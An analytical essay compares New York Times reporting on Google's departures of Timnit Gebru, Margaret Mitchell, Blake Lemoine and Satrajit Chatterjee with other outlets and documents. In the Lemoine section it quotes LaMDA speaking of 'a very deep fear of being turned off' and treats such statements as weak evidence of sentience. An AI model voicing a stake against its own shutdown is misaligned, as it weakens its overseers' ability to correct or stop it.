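# The New York Times on Google's AI ethics disputes: Gebru, Mitchell and Lemoine

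## What happened at Google between 2020 and 2022

Three employees who had raised ethical objections to Google's language technology left the company between December 2020 and July 2022. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both computer scientists, co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division, which studied harms such as bias in AI systems. Blake Lemoine was a software engineer who came to believe that LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a Google conversation system, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and sensations. Google says that Gebru resigned, but she says that it fired her. Google says it dismissed Mitchell and Lemoine for breaking company rules.

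The New York Times reported on all three cases. Readers can check its articles against other outlets' reporting and some of the documents. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains two important emails in full, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) is based on a draft of the research paper at the centre of the first dispute.

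### How a language model learns

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers take a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web, hide a word (often the next one), have the program guess it, and adjust the program's internal numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After enough repetitions, those numbers capture a great deal about which words go together. Google's BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and OpenAI's GPT-3 from almost half a trillion, according to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long reconstruction for WIRED. Nobody can read through that much text to clean it, so a model learns the prejudices in it along with the grammar. Gmail's suggested replies, for instance, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, until the Ethical AI team raised the problem. This way of learning also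 explains why a model can seem sentient. People write constantly about being afraid or lonely, so a model that has learned from their writing will produce convincing sentences about fear when a conversation leads there. One would expect such sentences whether or not the system felt anything, so they are weak evidence that it does.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" A stochastic parrot is a statistical mimic that repeats language without knowing what it implies. The paper surveys earlier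 work, with 128 references in the draft, and contains no new experiments. Simonite reports that one academic who saw the submitted version found it "middle of the road".

MIT Technology Review described four concerns, the first of which was the environmental impact and financial cost of large models. Gebru and her co-authors cited a 2019 study in which Emma Strubell and her collaborators estimated the emissions from training language models. They estimated that training one model with neural architecture search, an automated search through many possible designs, would produce the equivalent of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about the lifetime output of five average American cars. For a version of BERT, the estimate was 1,438 pounds, close to that of a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. The larger figure is a poor guide to the emissions from training an ordinary model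 at the time, since few models come out of such a search. However, both figures cover training a model only once, and developers train and retrain many times. Gebru and her co-authors also argued that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit from large models, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

The paper next raised concerns about the training data. Text from the internet includes racist and sexist language, but there were also less obvious problems. Movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter have tried to change the words people use, and a model trained on a huge amount of web text will not be attuned to the new vocabulary. Communities with little internet access write little of that text, so a model's output will mostly reflect the habits of rich countries. And when a data set is too large to document, nobody can properly audit it for bias.

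The third concern was that companies keep investing in models that manipulate language more accurately, because these models can make money, so less work goes into systems that might actually understand language or that need only small, carefully chosen data sets. Lastly, the co-authors worried that fluent text creates an illusion of meaning, which makes it useful for misinformation and can make its errors hard to spot. They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

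Google used BERT in its search engine, and search had brought in $26.3 billion in the most recent quarter, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. This commercial interest gave the company a possible motive for suppressing the paper, but does not prove that it acted for that reason.

### Gebru's exit

Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the paper that autumn, and he wrote back that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department. The team submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day, Vice reported.

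On Thursday 19 November, a meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar at a few hours' notice. Megan Kacholia, a Google Research vice president who managed Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, told her to retract the paper by 27 November or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the unnamed reviewers thought the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. They offered no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. Kacholia answered on Monday 30 November by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or taken the names off, Gebru told MIT Technology Review in an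 interview two weeks later.

On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. Google treated one as a resignation and the other as misconduct.

In the first email, sent to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team was stable.

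Gebru sent the second email to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at the company's AI lab. "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," she told her colleagues, referring to documents about diversity. She wrote that about 14% of the organisation's hires that year were women, compared with 39% of Bengio's, although he had no incentive to hire them. She described the order to retract the paper as a way of silencing marginalised people, and suggested that her colleagues work on holding leaders accountable and on pressure from outside. Platformer dated the email to the previous week, but Dean, writing on Thursday 3 December, said it was sent "just this week", which fits Simonite's date of Tuesday.

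Kacholia replied on Wednesday 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru first heard of it from one of her staff, who wrote to ask whether she had resigned. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* reproduces her tweet saying "I hadn't resigned." She said she had set conditions and offered to work out a last date if Google could not meet them.

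The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether to call Gebru's departure a resignation or a dismissal. Gebru had said in writing that she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them. But she had not set a date and expected to discuss one after her vacation. Google chose the date itself and, in Kacholia's email, cited her conduct as the reason for the hurry. Employers usually explain a dismissal that way, which is hard to reconcile with Google's use of the word "resignation".

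Dean gave the company's explanation in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that the research division requires two weeks to review a paper, but Gebru's group had shared theirs with a day's notice and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said a team from several parts of the company had then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". In his view, its discussion of the environmental impact of large models left out recent work on making them more efficient, and its discussion of bias left out recent work on reducing it. He said that he and Kacholia had made the decision, and that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone they had consulted. He also told staff that she had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes, which overstates what she wrote.

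Other researchers doubted that missing citations were the real problem. The draft did mention some efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, MIT Technology Review found, but argued that these were not enough, and the conference later accepted it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. But some Google researchers told Simonite that managers often objected to papers about AI and that authors could usually resolve the objections. Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Simonite could not establish who first wanted the paper stopped, or why, and some at Google suspected a turf dispute with other teams working on responsible AI.

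By mid-morning on 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. The signatories asked Google to explain how it had reviewed the paper and to commit to academic freedom. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed. A later petition page by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants gives the totals as 2,695 and 4,302. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised an investigation.

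### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell stayed on as head of the team and publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 Google cut off Mitchell's access to its network. The company said its systems had locked her account automatically after detecting that it had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several outside accounts (Kahn, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, 20 January 2021).

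Accounts of what Mitchell had been doing differ slightly. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* cites a source who said she had searched corporate correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. Mitchell said she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021). Simonite's sources inside Google described a script that retrieved Mitchell's own notes of allegedly discriminatory incidents from her work email. None of this rules out Google's account, since a search for evidence can also collect confidential files.

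Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It said a review had confirmed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". It did not identify the documents in that statement. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, had said at the time of the lockout that it was concerned about retaliation.

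On the same day, Google told staff it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not publish the findings, but it said it would tie executives' pay to diversity goals. Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity", and at a staff meeting he accepted "some amount of responsibility" for the loss of trust, according to The National's *Google fires another AI researcher despite outcry of staff*.

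### Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine thought that Google might be wronging its language model, whereas Gebru and Mitchell worried about what such models might do to people. In their paper, they warned against reading meaning into fluent text.

Lemoine had worked with LaMDA since 2021. He and a colleague sent a report on its supposed sentience to 200 Google employees, according to Live Science's *Google AI 'is sentient,' software engineer claims before being suspended*. Two executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, rejected his evidence. In the transcripts Lemoine released, LaMDA produced statements about "a very deep fear of being turned off" and about wanting everyone to understand that it was a person. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told the Washington Post in an interview that made the case famous. He said it made no difference whether a person had a brain or a billion lines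 of code. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, replied that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claims and found a lot of evidence against them. He said systems like LaMDA imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy. Live Science dates the leave to Monday 13 June, which must be wrong, because Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) appeared on 12 June and puts it in the previous week. Lemoine did not tweet the transcript until Saturday 11 June, so the tweet probably did not cause the suspension. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Fires Engineer Who Claimed Company's AI Is Sentient*, gave other grounds: he had contacted members of the government about his concerns and hired a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Lemoine,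 who describes himself as a Christian mystic, also accused colleagues and executives of religious discrimination.

Google dismissed Lemoine on Friday 22 July 2022. He broke the news himself hours later while recording a podcast, according to Kantrowitz's *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). Maruf's *Google fires engineer who contended its AI technology was sentient* reports that Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" but said it dismissed him for violating its employment and data security policies. As with Mitchell, the company's stated reason was his handling of information rather than his opinion.

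### The Times articles

Six articles make up the core of The Times's coverage. Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi wrote the first. The bylines of the other five still need checking against The Times itself, as do the dates and titles of four of them. The exception is the May 2022 report, *Another Firing Among Google's A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord*, which is mainly about a fourth researcher, Satrajit Chatterjee, and covers Gebru and Mitchell as background. Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, shortly after refusing to publish his team's rebuttal of a Google paper on using AI to design chips. Google said it had cause and that the rebuttal did not meet its standards.

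| Date | Title | Byline | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Dec. 2020 | *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.* | Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi | News report |
| 15 March 2021 | *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* | Cade Metz | Feature |
| 2 May 2022 | *Another Firing Among Google's A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord* | Daisuke Wakabayashi and Cade Metz | News report |
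| 12 June 2022 | *Google Sidelines Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Sentient* | Nico Grant and Cade Metz | News report |
| 23 July 2022 | *Google Fires Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Conscious* | Nico Grant | News report |
| 5 Aug. 2022 | *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* | Cade Metz | Explainer |

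## The Times on Gebru and Mitchell, checked against the documents

The Times's first article on the dispute, *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.*, appeared on 3 December 2020, a day after Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her. Metz and Wakabayashi drew on an interview with Gebru, her email to the mailing list, the draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper and Dean's note to staff. Dean's note was their only source for the company's side, because a Google spokesman declined to comment.

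### Paper, email or criticism

According to the headline, Gebru said that Google had fired her over the paper, which is not quite what she had said. The Columbia Journalism Review newsletter *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quotes her tweet: "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies." Metz and Wakabayashi reported the tweet in their second paragraph, after an opening sentence that linked her exit to her criticism of minority hiring and of bias in AI. They first mentioned the disputed paper in the sixteenth paragraph, where Gebru explains that Google's treatment of it caused the exasperation in her email.

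The headline presents an inference about causes as Gebru's own statement. In fairness to the headline, she would probably have written neither of that Tuesday's emails if Google had not ordered her to retract the paper. But the inference does not fully explain Google's response. In a passage that Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* reproduces, Simonite wrote that it was unclear why her resistance "prompted a snap decision to eject her".

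A more serious problem is how the Times reported the conditions Gebru set for staying. Metz and Wakabayashi wrote that "in the email sent Tuesday evening" she said she would resign after an appropriate time if Google could not explain why it wanted the paper retracted and answer other concerns. The only email they had mentioned was the one to the mailing list, so a reader will wrongly assume that she made the threat there. The full text of that email in Platformer contains no conditions, and VentureBeat noted that it does not mention resignation. Data Center Dynamics explained that the conditions were in a separate, unpublished email. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press also distinguished between the two emails.

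The confusion matters because Google treated the conditions as a resignation and the message to the list as misconduct. Gebru quoted Kacholia's line about behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" on Twitter, as CJR reported. Metz and Wakabayashi left the line out, though it is some of the best evidence that Google was dismissing her and not simply taking her at her word. They also left out Dean's complaint that Gebru wanted the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, which helps Google's case because it is a much larger demand than a request for an explanation.

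The Times was also imprecise about Gebru's email to the list. It quoted her as writing, "Your life starts getting worse when you start advocating for underrepresented people." In Platformer's text she wrote "your life gets worse", and went on in the same sentence to complain about leaders who do not want to give good performance ratings. The reporters may have had a different copy, and the meaning hardly changes, but quotations should be exact. The Times also wrote that the email expressed exasperation over Google's response to efforts to increase minority hiring and draw attention to bias in AI. The email's hiring figures are about women, and Gebru does not mention bias in AI or the subject of her paper, although more than half of the email is about how managers had handled the paper.

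Metz and Wakabayashi reported three things from Dean's note, which were his remark about "a difficult moment", his respect for "her decision to resign" and his complaint that the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias. They left out his other complaints, about the short notice, the missing research on efficient models and Gebru's message on diversity work. Some of these were weak, but they were Google's case, and readers saw little of it. Reporting the complaint about efficient models would also have required some explanation of the paper's environmental argument. The article covers only one of the paper's four concerns, the risk that models will produce biased and hateful language.

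Metz and Wakabayashi presented Gebru's exit as a sign of tension between Google's "outspoken work force and its buttoned-up senior management". They recalled protests over sexual harassment and government contracts, and reported that the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had just accused Google of illegally surveilling two employees before firing them. They also presented the exit as a story about race in Silicon Valley, with a paragraph on Black employees leaving the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Both subjects were relevant, since Gebru complained about how Google treated Black women and about managers silencing her. But neither does much to explain why Google objected to this particular paper. The company's dependence on AI might explain it, and the article covers that in two paragraphs near the end, which include Sundar Pichai's comparison of AI to electricity or fire.

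### What Google accused Mitchell of

Metz had much less material on 19 February 2021. *A second Google A.I. researcher says the company fired her* is a short item based mainly on a tweet from Mitchell ("I'm fired") and a statement from Google. Mitchell said that evening that she would comment soon. Metz's opening sentence reports Mitchell as saying that Google fired her after she criticised its treatment of employees working on bias, but her tweet gave no reason. The headline is more cautious than necessary, since it attributes the firing only to Mitchell although Google had confirmed it. Reuters' *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* attributed the news to both sides.

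Metz fairly paraphrased Google's charge that Mitchell had taken "confidential documents and private employee data" from its network. His account of Google's earlier accusation, made in January, is less accurate. He wrote that, according to Axios, Google had previously said Mitchell "had tried to remove such files". Google's statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2021) described a completed act involving thousands of files and outside accounts, but Metz called it an attempt and omitted both details. The words "such files" also imply that Google had already described the files as confidential or as other people's private data, which it had not.

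The item leaves out relevant facts on both sides. It does not mention what Mitchell was looking for in her messages, although a source had told Axios. It also omits what Reuters reported, that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, which would have shown readers how Google reached its decision.

By 15 March, Metz was giving a version much closer to Mitchell's. In *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, Metz (2021) wrote that Mitchell had searched her own Google email for material to support her and Gebru's position and forwarded emails to another account, "which somehow got her into trouble". Google had given its reason three weeks earlier, and Metz had reported it, but "somehow" suggests that the reason was a mystery. Near the end of the feature, he noted that Dean told a staff meeting that Mitchell had violated the code of conduct and security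 policies. He never mentioned the confidential documents or the other employees' data, so readers could not tell that the contents of the files were in question.

Metz had grounds for scepticism, because Google's public statement did not identify the documents and the company declined to comment for the feature. But he could have stated the charge in a sentence and then questioned it. He was similarly brisk with Gebru's case, writing that Google had pushed her out "without a clear explanation". Dean had written an explanation in December. Many researchers found it unconvincing, but that is different from Google not giving a clear one.

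### The argument about who builds AI

The Google dispute takes up only part of the March feature, which Metz wrote in the first person and adapted from his book *Genius Makers*. He spends most of it arguing that a largely white, male workforce builds its own biases into AI. The feature opens at a 2016 conference in Barcelona, where Gebru remembered counting six other Black people among more than 5,500 attendees. Metz then describes how bias gets into a system through the examples engineers choose to train it on. If they do not notice who is missing from those examples, the system will work badly for the missing people, and the engineers may not notice that either.

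Metz's best example comes from Clarifai, a New York start-up where Deborah Raji worked in 2017. She looked through the faces used to train its facial recognition software and found that more than 80% were white, and that more than 70% of the white people were men. Clarifai was also building a pornography filter, which it trained on pornographic images and, as harmless examples, stock photographs. White people dominated the stock photographs but not the pornography, so the system was learning to treat Black people as pornographic. Raji saw the problem, but according to Metz, her colleagues did not.

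The numbers people remember from the feature are about faces. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, worked with Gebru on a 2018 study of commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Metz gives these error rates for that study and for a later test of Amazon's service by Buolamwini and Raji:

| Company | Photographs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the 2018 study | Lighter-skinned men | About 1% |
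| Microsoft | Darker-skinned women | About 21% |
| IBM | Darker-skinned women | 35% |
| Amazon | Lighter-skinned men | 0% |
| Amazon | Darker-skinned women | 31% |

Metz quoted Amazon's reply that the researchers had run tests "inconsistent with how the service is designed to be used", and reported that in June 2020 the company stopped selling the technology to police for at least a year. Amazon's objection has some merit, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. But a gap of 31 percentage points on the task that Buolamwini and Raji tested is hard to dismiss.

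These figures show that the services worked much worse for some people than for others, but not that the makeup of the workforce was the cause. Establishing that would require comparing products from more and less diverse teams, or at least knowing how each company chose its data. Metz offers mostly Raji's experience, which is plausible evidence from one company. The argument also fits image systems better than the language models in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Nobody picks the sentences in a huge scrape of the web one by one, so a more diverse team could choose different sources or insist on a smaller collection, but it could not simply spot the bad examples. Metz describes the paper as being about bias against women and people of color, and again leaves out its argument about size.

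Metz disclosed that Google's publicists arranged a long talk for him with Mitchell after he told them in 2018 that he was writing a book about AI. He found it "refreshing" to hear from someone so focused on bias. So the company had used Mitchell to present itself to the same reporter who later wrote about her removal. The disclosure lets readers allow for his sympathy with her. It is also decent evidence for a complaint in the December article by Julien Cornebise, a former researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, who said that large technology companies support ethics work only while it brings more good publicity than scrutiny.

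### Chatterjee and the chip paper

The New York Times wrote about Gebru and Mitchell again on 2 May 2022, as background to the dismissal of Satrajit Chatterjee. Wakabayashi and Metz relied on four people who were not permitted to speak openly and on written statements from Google.

The dispute began when Google asked Chatterjee, who had worked at Intel, to see whether it could sell or license its AI method for laying out computer chips. He questioned in an internal email whether Google had tested the method rigorously. Google later submitted a revised paper to the journal Nature, without the names of two authors who had worked closely with him and shared his concerns. It then let Chatterjee and others write a rebuttal, which an internal committee rejected. The group wanted to take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Soon afterwards, Google told Chatterjee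 that he no longer worked there.

This report gives Google's side more space than the earlier ones did. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, defended the original paper. Anna Goldie, one of its two lead authors, said that Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019, that she and her co-author Azalia Mirhoseini had turned him down, and that he had since waged "a campaign of misinformation" against them. Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said that he was only seeking scientific transparency.

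The Times article as it circulated that day does not mention harassment. According to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*, Wakabayashi tweeted that one of the paper's authors accused Chatterjee of harassing her, and Google pointed to the tweet as a further response. The next day Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022), a Reuters story, opened by reporting that Google had fired him after colleagues accused him of harassing behaviour. Burgess denied the accusation. Google would not tell Reuters why it had dismissed him, so neither outlet knew the reason. Their accounts suggest different causes, because the Times placed the dismissal after the rejected rebuttal and Reuters placed it after the accusation.

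Chatterjee sued on 6 May. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he went further than The Times did and accused Google of fraudulent claims about its chip design method. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reported that in July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed his claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation to proceed. According to the court's summary, he alleged that Google fired him for threatening to take his suspicions to the chief executive and the board. The Times gave the same order of events, but its unnamed sources may have been close to Chatterjee, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Google called the matter a disagreement between scientists. The science remained in dispute. Two papers in 2023 cast doubt on the method, and Google DeepMind later published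 a reply, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Wakabayashi and Metz called the case part of a "familiar pattern of dismissals and dueling claims of wrongdoing". But Chatterjee's objections had nothing to do with hiring or biased language, so the cases are alike only in that each researcher criticised Google's work and lost their job. A better link is the belief among some researchers, reported later in the article, that the Nature paper had skipped an approval process Dean had called necessary after Gebru's exit. Google and Goldie replied that the changes from an earlier version were too small to need approval. If the researchers were right, Google was stricter with papers that criticised its technology than with one that promoted it.

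### The story retold in 2023

In April 2023, The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* gave the episode two sentences. The long investigation drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents, and was mainly about how the two companies had released chatbots over the objections of their own reviewers. It said that in 2020 Google "blocked" Gebru and Mitchell from publishing a paper on the abusive or discriminatory language that large models could produce, and that the researchers were then "pushed out".

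"Blocked" is too strong, since the paper came out anyway, and Metz's feature had linked to a copy in March 2021. On Mitchell, the 2023 version is clearer than the feature because it includes both the accusation, that she violated the code of conduct, and the act, saving "some work emails to a personal Google Drive account". But "some work emails" suggests far less material than Google's "thousands of files".

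The Times had also changed the setting. It now mentioned diversity only in a clause and presented the Stochastic Parrots paper as an early warning about products that were by then on sale. It put the paper beside the case of El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time Google researcher who wrote that the biggest models were more vulnerable to cyberattacks and posed unusual privacy risks. Google refused to let him publish in January 2022, and he released his paper through his university. This setting probably suits Stochastic Parrots better than the one The Times gave it in 2020, since the paper was about the risks of building ever larger models. But it can also mislead, because Google was still holding back such products when it objected to the paper. The Times reported that in 2020 Google judged its own chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, three years before it rushed out the same kind of product.

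### From "said she was fired" to "Google fired"

Over these articles The Times changed how it described the two exits.

| Article | Gebru | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and Wakabayashi, 3 Dec. 2020 | "said she was fired" | Still at Google |
| Metz, 19 Feb. 2021 | "said that she had been fired" | "said she was fired" |
| Metz, 15 March 2021 | "forced out", "pushed out", "her firing" | "forced out", "the company removed her" |
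| The New York Times, 2 May 2022 | "Google fired" | "the company fired" |
| The New York Times, April 2023 | "pushed out" | "pushed out" |

In December 2020 The Times reported Gebru's claim that she had been fired, along with Dean's reference to a resignation. By May 2022 it was writing "Google fired" as a statement of fact, without mentioning that Google disagreed. The change is harmless for Mitchell, because Google agreed that it had dismissed her, but it treats the main point in dispute about Gebru as settled.

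Google had not changed its position in between. Pichai wrote in December 2020 that Gebru had "left Google unhappily", according to CJR. Dean apologised in February 2021, as Bloomberg reported, but Fortune (2021) wrote that month that Google insisted she had resigned, and Simonite found it still saying so in June. The most important evidence, that Google had ended her employment early and cited her conduct, was public within days of her exit. Simonite's reconstruction added Kacholia's wording and made clear that there had been two emails. That strengthened the case for "fired" before the 2022 article, but it came too late to explain the change in Metz's feature. (The Times updated the feature in June 2023, so some of its wording may be later than the original.)

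"Forced out" was justified from the start because Google chose Gebru's last day, and the documents support even "fired" better than "resigned". But The Times never told readers why it had stopped attributing "fired" to her. In 2022, it could also have briefly noted that Google still called her departure a resignation.

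## The Times on Lemoine and machine sentience

Reporters could check much of what Gebru and Google said about each other against emails and a draft paper, but they had nothing comparable for checking Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. The transcripts he published are weak evidence of feeling, so reporters had to weigh his testimony against the opinions of Google and other experts.

### The reports on Lemoine

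Tiku (2022) broke the story in the Washington Post on 11 June with *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. The Times followed a day later with *Google Sidelines Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Sentient*, which Deccan Herald reprinted. A shorter reprint, *Sentient AI capable of discrimination* (2022), confirms that Nico Grant and Cade Metz wrote the Times article. They credited the Post with the news of Lemoine's suspension but also interviewed him themselves.

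The interview's new details were mostly about Lemoine's dispute with Google. He said that the day before Google suspended him, he gave a US senator's office documents he claimed were evidence of religious discrimination by the company and its technology. He said the human resources department had discriminated against his beliefs, and that people at the company had "repeatedly questioned my sanity" and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist. He had told executives as senior as Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, that LaMDA was a child of seven or eight, and he wanted Google to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

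Grant and Metz rightly attributed the discrimination complaint to Lemoine but did not report any response to it from Google. The statement they quoted from Google spokesman Brian Gabriel was about sentience. Google added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA and reached a different conclusion from Lemoine's.

The article cites two outside researchers against Lemoine. Emaad Khwaja, who was working on similar technology at two University of California campuses, said, "If you used these systems, you would never say such things." Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Meta, said such systems were not powerful enough to attain true intelligence. Both arguments are weak, since Lemoine had used LaMDA for months and LeCun was talking about intelligence rather than sentience. An animal with little intelligence can still feel pain. But Grant and Metz were right about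 the balance of opinion. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found almost complete agreement among researchers who normally argue with one another.

The Post had better evidence than the Times. Tiku tried LaMDA herself and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said that it did not and that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had told her what it thought she wanted to hear. If he was right, the same explanation applies to his own transcripts, since he did treat it like a person. The Times article does not mention this test or quote the transcripts, so its readers had to take one side's word.

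Tiku also reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two executives who rejected Lemoine's evidence, had just argued in the Economist that neural networks were advancing toward consciousness. This suggests that opinion inside Google was less settled than Grant and Metz made it sound, though it hardly vindicates Lemoine.

Like the report on Chatterjee a month earlier, the June article places its subject in a series of disputes. Grant and Metz wrote that Google's research organisation had spent years "mired in scandal and controversy", and that the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell, after they criticised Google's language models, still cast a shadow on it. The word "after" suggests that the criticism led to the dismissals, which Google denies. Those earlier departures help explain why Lemoine's suspension was news, and Kahn thought the story might have got much less attention without them.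 But Grant and Metz didn't mention that the Stochastic Parrots paper had warned about people seeing meaning in fluent text, which is the closest connection between the cases. Without it, a reader could easily take Lemoine for an ally of Gebru and Mitchell making a similar complaint.

The Times reported Lemoine's dismissal on 23 July in Nico Grant's *Google Fires Engineer Who Claims Its A.I. Is Conscious*. According to ForkLog's *Google fired engineer who claimed AI had achieved consciousness*, a summary of that article, Google answered his claims by noting that LaMDA had gone through 11 separate reviews. BBC's *Blake Lemoine* gives the same number from the company's statement. Neither account describes what the reviews examined. Google mentioned them alongside its work on responsible development, so they may have dealt with ordinary matters such as offensive or inaccurate output rather than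 sentience. The number of reviews is therefore not much evidence about whether LaMDA felt anything.

### Gebru and Mitchell's warning

Gebru and Mitchell (2022) made the missing connection themselves in *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, a Washington Post opinion article of 17 June, where they wrote that Lemoine's belief was "exactly what we had warned would happen". They argued that people tend to assume anything humanlike means something by what it says, and so perceive a mind where there is only pattern matching. To show how prejudiced a language model's output could be, they cited a study in which GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100.

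Gebru and Mitchell put much of the blame on companies. Agüera y Arcas had dismissed Lemoine's claims but had also described LaMDA as an "artificial cerebral cortex". Gebru and Mitchell saw a profit motive in such language, because firms were trying to build a system that could do any human task without pay. They also argued that calling a product sentient makes its errors look like the acts of an independent being, when a company made the decisions that led to them. This is probably their best point, because Google would be answerable for a system it built and released whether or not LaMDA was sentient.

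"Exactly" is a little strong, since the 2020 paper was about reading meaning and intent into text, and Lemoine went on to infer feelings and a soul. But his account of how he came to his belief fits the warning well. He told Tiku he was drawn in by LaMDA's remark that it did not need money because it was an AI, which he took for self-awareness. Gebru and Mitchell were less careful about their own history. They wrote that Google was unhappy with the paper and then fired them, but did not mention that Google had accused Mitchell of taking files.

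### Metz's explanation

Two weeks after Lemoine's dismissal, Metz (2022), in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?*, tried to explain why people believe that AI is sentient. He began with the people who build the technology, who he thought confuse what they hope for with what they have made. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a jazz band, had built a robot singer called Desdemona to mimic the language of his books. During one performance he felt that it was sentient, but a few minutes later he realised that this was nonsense. Metz thought many of Goertzel's colleagues were worse at recognising such mistakes. He mentioned Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist of OpenAI, who had said in February 2022 that the technology might be "slightly conscious".

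Metz traced the habit back to 1958, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the Perceptron, a machine that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt predicted that it would one day recognise faces and spoken commands, and in theory become conscious. The Perceptron could do none of this when he died 13 years later. Metz also reported that neural networks, which are based on the same idea, learned to recognise images and speech once researchers had enough data and computing power. Rosenblatt was right about some of the abilities but wrong about the timing. His example is a good reason to distrust researchers' timetables, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can recognise a conscious machine.

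Metz's explanation for everyone else was the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute a mind to a machine that shows even slight signs of human behaviour. The name comes from Eliza, an automated psychotherapist that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the mid-1960s. It asked people to expand on what they had typed or repeated their words back to them. In Weizenbaum's published example, a woman wrote that men were all alike, and Eliza asked in what way. When she wrote "my boyfriend made me come here", it replied "your boyfriend made you come here". People confided in it and took comfort from its replies. Weizenbaum was surprised that brief contact with such a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

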